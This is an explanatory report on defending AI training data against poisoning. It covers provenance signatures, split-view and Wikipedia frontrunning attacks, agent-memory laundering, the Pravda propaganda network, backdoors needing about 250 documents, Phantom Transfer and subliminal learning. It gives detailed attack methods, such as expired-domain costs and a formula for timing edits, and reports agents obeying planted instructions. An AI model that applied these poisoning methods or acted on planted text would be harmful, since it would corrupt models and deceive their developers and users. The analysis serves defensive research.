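The key belonged to a genuine Nikon camera and nobody had stolen it, and the hash matched, but the signature certified a capture that had never taken place. This casts doubt on C2PA's guidance about attacks that feed a model special inputs to extract information from it. The guidance states that a valid signature traceable to the sensing device "provides assurance" that the input is not part of such an attack, but the pug image had that kind of signature.

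Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. This was the right response, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why it was not enough. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's service. The available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting the pug image. They rejected it when Horshack forced them to check. A developer that verifies signatures on training images should therefore make sure its software checks for revocations. Honest users also lost the credentials on their pictures because of the revocation. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

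Better cameras can close some of these gaps. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a separate check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. But an attacker can still put a small sticker on real road signs and photograph them. The camera would work correctly and the signature would be entirely accurate, yet the pictures could be used to plant a backdoor triggered by the sticker.

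### An origin lost in rewriting

Suppliers often process data before they sell it. One of the 20 might collect posts from the motoring forum, have a language model rewrite them as questions and answers, and list the model as the source. That record is accurate but omits the forum, where anybody could have planted something. The rewriting might ruin a backdoor that depends on an exact phrase, but a slanted claim about a carmaker would probably survive.

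Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studied a closely related problem in AI agents that keep notes between sessions. An agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and summarises it in its own words. Weeks later, the agent finds the note, treats it as its own and acts on it. Louck calls this laundering. Laundering also works if a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text, or if the attacker plants several items that appear to confirm one another.

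In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an agent with no defence, and just as often against one that scored how trustworthy each note looked. Tracking which notes derived from which sources lowered the success rate to 47%. Louck then tried a stricter version that refused to act whenever a note's derivation was unclear. It stopped attacks that used summaries, but text repeated by a trusted tool still got through 74% of the time.

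Louck's own defence reduced the rate to zero. It records each item's origin on arrival, based on the channel it came through. Anything later made from that item inherits the trust level of its least trusted source, however innocent the new wording looks. The agent can take a consequential action based on untrusted material only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that particular action.

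The rule about inheritance would suit datasets well. The supplier would have to label the posts as open forum text when it collects them, and the rewritten questions and answers would keep that label. But the guarantee assumes that the original labels are correct, and the supplier writes them. The protection also covers only actions such as payments. Louck acknowledges that untrusted notes can still bias an agent's answers. Training is more like that case, because every record has some influence on the model and nobody can ask for a second source later.

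A correct label also doesn't prove that a dataset is complete or accurate. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) objects that an attacker can leave out or reorder messages without falsifying the origin of any of them. A supplier could likewise sell only genuine forum posts but drop every one that criticises a certain carmaker. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, stresses that a label for the channel doesn't show whether the material is true, since trusted and untrusted channels can both carry accurate or false material. Karunanidhi tested a memory system that strongly favoured trusted channels, and its accuracy fell to about 4% when the information needed to answer the questions had arrived through untrusted ones. A developer who refused all data from open sources would be less exposed to poisoning by strangers, but might lose much of what it wanted the model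 to learn.

### The case for signing

Signatures are still worth having, partly because they let developers keep relying on earlier inspections. One of SLSA's main purposes is to let users rely on a review of a program's source code when they use the finished product. Similarly, if a developer pays an expert to inspect Supplier 14's file in March, a matching hash in June shows that the expert's findings still apply, though not how reliable they are. Without the hash, the developer couldn't rule out that somebody had swapped the file in April, and would have to pay for another inspection.

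Signatures also narrow down who could have poisoned the data. Suppose the developer discovers a backdoor in its model and identifies the 250 records responsible. If the files were unsigned, the suspects would include people at all 20 suppliers, the developer's own staff, and anybody who could have intercepted a delivery. Signatures let the developer trace the records to one file and conclude that the culprit added them before Supplier 14 signed it. The supplier can't easily deny that it delivered them, unless it can make a good case that somebody stole its key. Google similarly argues that a tampered copy of a model will either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it.

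How much this deters people depends on what they have to lose. In the xz case, the signatures led to the name Jia Tan, and an attacker can invent a name. Supplier 14 is a company with contracts and other customers, and it would be liable for the 250 records even if its managers didn't know about them. That gives it a reason to vet its freelancers and check their work before it signs. The deterrent is weaker if the poison is unlikely to be discovered, and it doesn't apply to a stranger on a public forum who has signed nothing.

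## Can provenance protect data collected from the web?

Much pretraining data comes from people on the web whom the developer doesn't know and who haven't signed the data. The developer can still record where and when it found each item and hash what it received. These records help against poisoning mainly when someone trustworthy has seen an original that the developer can compare with its own copy, and for much of the web nobody has.

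### Lists of links

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies of them could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer therefore downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the curator compiled the list.

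In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described how an attacker could exploit this delay. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different things at the same address. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what the old image addresses return. The attacker can't change the captions but can use them to decide which images to replace. If a caption mentions an apple, the attacker can put any picture at that address, and a model trained on the pair will learn to connect the picture with apples.

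At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) for $60 a year, or at least 0.05% for $1,000. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, because its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total. In 2025, the NSA guidance still quoted the $60 and $1,000 figures from the 2023 research, with no new price measurements.

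Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to see whether anyone would have received poisoned data. They logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on their own computers, using LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced for each target picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label they had chosen. When they tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, they succeeded for 90% of the targets.

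Researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack for real. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

To defend against this, the curator can publish a hash of every image, so that the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. If the curator computed the hashes before the attack, this stops split-view poisoning completely. But it also discards images that a website has resized, cropped or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this on CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, using original copies from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have rejected the other 1.8 million,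 or 62% of what was available. Nearly all of these were presumably harmless, since Carlini and colleagues had searched CC3M for attacks.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. However, an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

After the researchers warned the publishers, six datasets began to offer hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but users have to switch it on. LAION-400M's publishers made their hashes optional too, because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes at all. Even published hashes may go unused. For each of two older face datasets with hashes, the researchers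 looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that verified the hashes.

The protection a hash gives also depends on what it covers and when it was computed. LAION-5B had earlier come with hashes of only the addresses and captions, which would still have matched if an image had been replaced. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original image files of LAION-400M no longer exist, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had swapped an image before that download, the check would now accept the attacker's version and reject the original.

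The NSA advises curators to revisit the addresses periodically and verify that any changed item is clean. This could keep many of the harmless images from being discarded, but someone would have to check 1.8 million changed images for CC3M alone, and LAION-400M is more than 100 times as large.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes regular snapshots of all its articles instead. Everyone can download the same file, so an attacker can't give the developer different content from what the curator saw. But an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot program copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

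Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the timing is predictable. The program starts on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition, works through the articles in numerical order and takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the pace barely changes from one snapshot to the next. An attacker can therefore estimate when the program will copy a given article:

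t ≈ t₀ + (s − s₀)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, s₀ is the start of the previous one, and s is when the program copied the article for the previous snapshot. If the program reached the article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably do so again. Most of the researchers' predictions were within about 30 minutes of the actual time.

The attacker has to edit shortly before the program copies the article, so that editors have little time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues combined their prediction errors with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverse changes. They estimated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. They made no edits themselves. The calculation leaves out account bans and limits on editing speed, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would poison such a large share of Wikipedia.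 The NSA guidance omits this reservation and states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia".

The figure is more useful as the success rate of a single attempt, because someone who cares about one article can repeat the edit and force volunteers to undo it each time. Smaller editions are often easier targets because the program gets through them faster and more predictably. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were more exposed than English. The median across languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

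A signature on the snapshot doesn't help. Suppose an attacker adds a false sentence at 14:00, the program copies the article at 14:20, and a volunteer removes the sentence at 14:50. Wikimedia then signs the finished snapshot. The live article is clean, but the signed copy still contains the sentence. If another website offered a copy with the sentence removed, its hash wouldn't match the signed snapshot's, so a developer who checked it would reject the clean copy and train on the poisoned one.

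Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots:

- **Random order.** If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker couldn't predict when an article's turn would come. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be in place for only about a tenth of that period, and roughly 90% of articles would escape. The protection is weaker if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.
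- **Delayed release.** Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Only trusted editors' changes should count, or attackers could use the delay to delete good material.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described snapshots taken at known times and recommended that collectors such as Wikipedia adopt these defences.

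A developer could probably get much of the benefit of a delay without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikipedia publishes a list of all edits with their exact times, which is a much better provenance record than most websites offer. The developer could look up which edits volunteers reversed in the days after the snapshot and delete those passages from its copy. Provenance would then help remove poison, but only because people had read and judged the text.

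None of these defenses works against edits that nobody reverses. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia articles cite the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. If such a citation looks respectable enough to stay, the editor who adds it doesn't need to time the edit.

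### Crawls of the open web

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and each monthly release holds about two billion items. Nobody examined these pages before the crawler saved them, so there is no trusted original to compare them with. Fully vetting public datasets is also impractical for any single organisation, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

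A developer usually knows the address a page came from and when it was collected, but not who wrote it. One page of the motoring forum may hold posts by fifty people, a domain may have changed owners since last year, and a news site may carry paid press releases.

A crawler may not see the same page as a human visitor. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that leads unauthorised AI crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-written pages. Cloudflare wants to waste the crawlers' time, but an attacker could use the same technique to give poisoned text to crawlers and ordinary text to everyone else, so a person who later checked the address would find nothing wrong.

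Authenticating web data would make the record of which address it came from more reliable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems called oracles, which use trusted hardware or cryptography to guarantee that data came from a particular website. With such a guarantee for every page, a developer would no longer have to trust the operator of the crawl not to invent or alter pages. But the guarantee covers only the source of the data, so an oracle that fetches a weather report can't establish that the report is accurate.

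Authentication wouldn't stop split-view poisoning either. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid web certificates for the expired domains they bought, so they could also log encrypted requests. An oracle would have correctly confirmed that any image they sent came from the listed domain.

One proposal is to check for agreement between websites, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. The NSA guidance recommends this for crawled data, because an attacker would have to poison a large number of sites. But sites are cheap to create. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports an estimate by the analysis group NewsGuard that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in one year. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* lists 306 domains associated with the network. A program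 that counts domains could mistake them for 306 independent sources. To count independent sources correctly, a developer has to know who runs each site, which its address doesn't reveal.

Requiring sources to agree also discards good data, since the only correct answer to a question about an old gearbox may be in a single forum thread. The most careful publishers may also be missing from the comparison, because some news sites block crawlers while others don't. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that this may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

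The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled data themselves not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists. A company that fine-tunes a small classifier could follow this advice, but a developer that needs trillions of tokens would find it much harder.

### Attempts to poison the web

People have tried to poison AI systems through the web, but their success is easy to overestimate because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can repeat a false page without having trained on it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, that is much too soon for the page to have gone through a training run, and web search is the likely explanation.

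The same caution applies to the campaigns of 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which is again an effect on search. The Poison Fountain campaign, which spreads links to faulty code, targets training itself, but its effect is still unknown. According to an anonymous source whom Landymore cites second-hand, its members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know something about how their employers filter data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter and review their data, and describes the narrower datasets of hospitals and banks as more attractive targets.

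There is better evidence that propaganda has reached the crawls. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The 40,000 pages are only 0.002% of a single monthly release, but they far exceed the 250 documents that can be enough for a backdoor.

Whether these pages have affected any model is unknown. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The researchers therefore used older material. They gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it would continue with the original text:

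| Material | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | Not reproduced |

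The Glassbridge pages were empty in Common Crawl because its crawler doesn't run the script that loads their text. Paid press releases on the same network didn't depend on the script, and the model could recite one of them.

The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on the article, though perhaps on a copy from somewhere else. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because Meta may have filtered the pages out or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Even if a model can recite an article from its first sentence, it may not repeat the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question. DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence about the Pravda network.

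The case people most often cite as a successful attack involves the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a short prompt mentioning Pliny made the model ignore its safety rules. Pliny is well known for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to do this, and had published a collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because the prompt reportedly worked without an internet connection, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

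This is possible, but the evidence is one prompt and the model's response to it. The people making the claim had no access to the training data, and one of them was Pliny, the jailbreaker whose influence they were describing. The model might have learned about Pliny from news reports or social media and responded to the name on that basis, or the prompt might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would have tested whether the name mattered, but they report no such comparison. If the model wasn't really offline, the response might also have come from web search. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which by Pliny's account worked through the model's search tool.

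Banerjee and Aarne later stated the claim more firmly, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", but their only source is the original account.

If DeepSeek kept good provenance records, they could show whether Pliny's collection was in the training data, though not whether it caused the behaviour. Such records might also have helped prevent the problem. The collection was openly a set of jailbreaks, so a developer that reviewed its data sources could have excluded the collection by its web address, without reading every file. An attacker could avoid this by putting the same text in a repository that looked like ordinary code.

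## Can inspecting the data show that it is free of poisoning?

If Pliny had put the jailbreaks in a repository that looked like ordinary code, a developer could have found them only by examining the contents. The same is true of the 250 backdoor records in Supplier 14's validly signed file. Each record contains a trigger and a planted response, which such a check might reveal.

Training datasets are so large that developers have to rely on programs to check them. These programs catch all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others, so when a program finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the data is clean.

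### How detectors work

The simplest detectors compare how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset that the developer trusts, then flag records containing words that are unusually common in the suspect one. If the trigger at Supplier 14 is a made-up word such as "BadMagick", it appears 250 times in the supplier's file and probably never in the reference, so the detector finds every poisoned record. But the detector can miss a trigger phrase that customers often use, because the poisoned records barely change the counts.

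Other detectors use a model's internal representation of each record, which is a long list of numbers the model computes when it processes the record. Similar records get similar lists. Poisoned records share a trigger and a purpose, so their lists may form a separate cluster, and the detector removes the records in it. This works only if the poisoned records resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data.

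A developer can also ask a language model to report anything suspicious in the records. Unlike a word count, the model can respond to what a text means, but it will miss any poisoning it doesn't recognise as dangerous.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on known attacks. Word counting and a judge each caught every record in two datasets, one that used "BadMagick" as a trigger and one that gives models the persona of Hitler. On a third dataset, built around Israeli dishes, the judge caught every record and word counting caught none. In a further test, a judge that had the attackers' codebook picked out all 1,035 answers containing a hidden code from among 1,035 ordinary ones.

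These results are a good reason to run the checks, which would stop a careless attacker or one who copies a published method. But in every test except "BadMagick", the detectors had either a description of the attack or a clean version of the same data for comparison. A developer who wants to certify a dataset has to worry about attacks that nobody has described.

### How little poison is enough

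Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, most people could not attack a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, because they would have to supply 100 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice as much text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents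 at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

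In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for every attack. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and documents full of random tokens should be easy to filter out. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

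Hu and colleagues did test a more harmful behaviour through the whole training process. With 2,500 poisoned documents, their agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. This is a weak effect, and it comes from a single training run, but the agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

### How accurate a filter has to be

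Suppose that an attack needs n poisoned documents to get into the training data and that a filter removes a fraction r of all poisoned documents. On average, the attacker then has to plant

N = n / (1 − r)

documents. Banerjee and Aarne work this out for an imaginary model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough, or about 287,000 tokens.

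| Share of poison the filter removes | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Even a filter that misses only one poisoned document in a thousand would therefore fail if about 0.0003% of the data were poisoned. That share rises to 0.00042% if we use the average document length Souly and colleagues give, 1,680 tokens, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

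Still, the filter means the attacker must plant a thousand times as many documents. A single person would struggle to plant 250,000. That is about six times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in one Common Crawl release, so a well-funded propaganda network might manage it.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained. It also assumes that the filter never removes clean text. If the filter flagged 0.1% of clean text, it would remove 100 billion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones. The developer could tolerate that loss, but only about 0.3% of the removed text would be poison, so an inspector who sampled it could easily miss the attack.

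The least realistic assumption is that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. An attacker who finds one text that passes the filter can write 250 more like it, rather than producing 250,000 documents so that 250 get through. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work. Such tests would let the developer estimate r, but only for attacks it already knows about.

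A good filter is much more useful when the attacker can poison only a limited number of records. A filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned records would leave, on average, 0.25 of the 250 at Supplier 14. The attacker couldn't compensate by poisoning more records, because the whole file has only 50,000.

For pretraining data, Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can get close to this accuracy. They compared two ways of writing their poison. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a code change that mentioned which command runs at a certain file path. The prose version has no distinctive format for a filter to detect, and it also worked better. When the trigger was a type of file path, it made the largest model issue the command at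 least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

Developers also remove a lot of web text for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as poor quality. Graf and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much planted content survives crawling and this filtering. They concluded that attackers could feasibly get content into pretraining data through public comment sections.

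### Answers that look harmless

The attack that Draganov and colleagues call Phantom Transfer goes further, because its poisoned records contain neither a trigger nor any visible sign of what they teach. They made the records as follows:

1. They took the requests in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset with 52,000 examples.
2. They told a "teacher" model, either Google's Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer the requests briefly.
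3. They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for words connected with the target, such as "Parliament".
4. They had another model rate the remaining answers three times each, and deleted any in which it detected even slight affection for the target.
5. They fine-tuned a "student" model on what was left.

The remaining records look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For instance, the pro-UK teacher's explanation of an API was "A software intermediary." The researchers then asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often the answer was the target.

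The experiments covered four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the UK) and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B). The preference transferred in nearly every combination, even when the teacher and the student came from different companies. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the secret instruction almost never named the target. Preferences also transferred to three other students, but unevenly. Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time, and Gemma 4 12B only 6%.

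Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences that work on the data. One of these seems to be a control that removes 10% of the records at random, which leaves ten real defences. In some of them, the defender knew far more than any real developer would. One judge received a full description of the attack, including the target, the teacher model and examples of what to look for, but flagged only 1.4% of the records in the Catholicism dataset and 5.8% in the UK one. It removed some real traces, such as a list of forgotten party tasks that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, but the student still learned the preference from the other records.

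The table gives the percentage of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma's records:

| Target | Random removal | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions "marginal", which slightly understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the Stalin figure by three quarters here, and for GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite the training records before fine-tuning prevents backdoors. This makes sense for backdoors that depend on particular words, since rewriting can remove those words. Phantom Transfer seems to depend on something that a paraphrase partly preserves.

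Another defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned records for the same four targets. It sorted records into clean ones and the four kinds of poison with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering the data with this classifier eliminated the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

However, an attacker needs much more poison for this than for an ordinary backdoor. In most of the experiments, every record came from the teacher with the secret preference. When the researchers mixed in clean records, the effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

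Souly and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the two attacks teach the model different things. Clean data never shows the model what to do after a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct a backdoor. A general bias in favor of the UK affects the model's answers to many kinds of requests, so each clean answer may weaken that bias slightly. The experiments don't establish whether this is the reason.

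If Phantom Transfer's success depends on the share of records that are poisoned, an attacker who controls one of 20 suppliers, and so at most 5% of the records, might achieve little with it. A developer who has a single model write all its fine-tuning data would be much more exposed.

### Why it matters which model wrote the data

Phantom Transfer is a modified form of subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They then removed any output containing anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining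 examples. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it often said cats.

A filter that looks for references to cats can't find any in a list of numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues' format filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and the trait still passed to the model trained on the rest.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its content, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The proof covers only a single small step, so it doesn't establish how strong the trait will be after a full training run.

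Subliminal learning also works with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased texts were about something else, and by 18.1 points when the texts openly contradicted that preference.

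Because filtering the text may not help, the paper suggests tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data. Banerjee and Aarne similarly advise developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample. This record lets a developer avoid training a model on the output of a closely related one. If the generating model turns out to have a harmful trait, the developer also knows which data to throw out, even if it looks harmless.

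Egan and colleagues propose a way to find the trait itself. The developer takes several datasets on different subjects from the same teacher, fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each, and records how the parameters change. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the parameters by about the same amount each time, whereas the changes from useful skills should vary with the subject. The method therefore looks for changes that are large relative to how much they vary. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three datasets move a model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction and by 2, 8 and 5 in another. The second movement is larger on average, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the first and about 0.8 for the second, so the method picks the first. The developer can then exaggerate that change and see what the model starts talking about.

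Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences without prior information about them. But it always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It also works only if the developer knows which datasets came from the same teacher.

Subliminal learning may not be a serious danger in practice. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when they were missing, compared with 8.9% before training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive models,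 each trained on its predecessor's output. The traits faded or held steady, except in rare runs where they grew stronger and the model's writing also got worse.

It is also uncertain whether Phantom Transfer works as well with full fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for the open models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Phantom Transfer also complicates the advice about keeping records. The attack works between model families, so avoiding closely related models doesn't prevent it. Testing the teacher might not reveal it either, because Gemma 3 favored the UK only when the researchers instructed it to. A supplier could truthfully state that Gemma 3 generated the data, and a developer who tested Gemma 3 without that instruction would find nothing wrong. A useful record would have to include the instructions as well as the model's name, but the supplier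 writes the record and could leave them out.

### What the theory rules out

Each of these detectors fails on some attacks, and two theoretical results limit what any detector can do.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) showed that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, in a set of car photos, every car with a red sticker on the windscreen might have the label "taxi". The photos may come from a city where taxis carry such stickers, or an attacker may have added the stickers so that a model will classify any car with one as a taxi. The files could be identical in both cases, so a program that sees only the files must give the same answer for both.

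This means that every detector relies on an assumption, such as that poisoned records contain rare words or form a cluster, and fails when an attacker violates it. It doesn't prove that all backdoors are undetectable. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and built a detector with a mathematical guarantee under that assumption. The result also applies only to someone who has nothing but the data. Accurate information about where the data came from can settle a question that its contents leave open. For example, a developer who learns that the taxi photos came from a city without red stickers has good reason to be suspicious.

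*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) studies a dishonest trainer instead of a dishonest supplier. In its first construction, the trainer builds a digital signature check into a classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to the input, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Only the holder of the secret key can make such an input. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only submit inputs and look at the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one.

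An inspector who could examine that model's internals might notice the signature check. In the second construction, the trainer uses the data honestly and manipulates only the random numbers that the training program needs. Nobody can feasibly tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with all its parameters and training data, though this holds only for certain simple types of model and under a standard cryptographic assumption.

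In that case the data is clean and the model still has a backdoor, so a truthful certificate about the data would mislead a customer who cared about the model. But the proof doesn't cover today's large language models or show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor by supplying poisoned text.

### Testing the finished model

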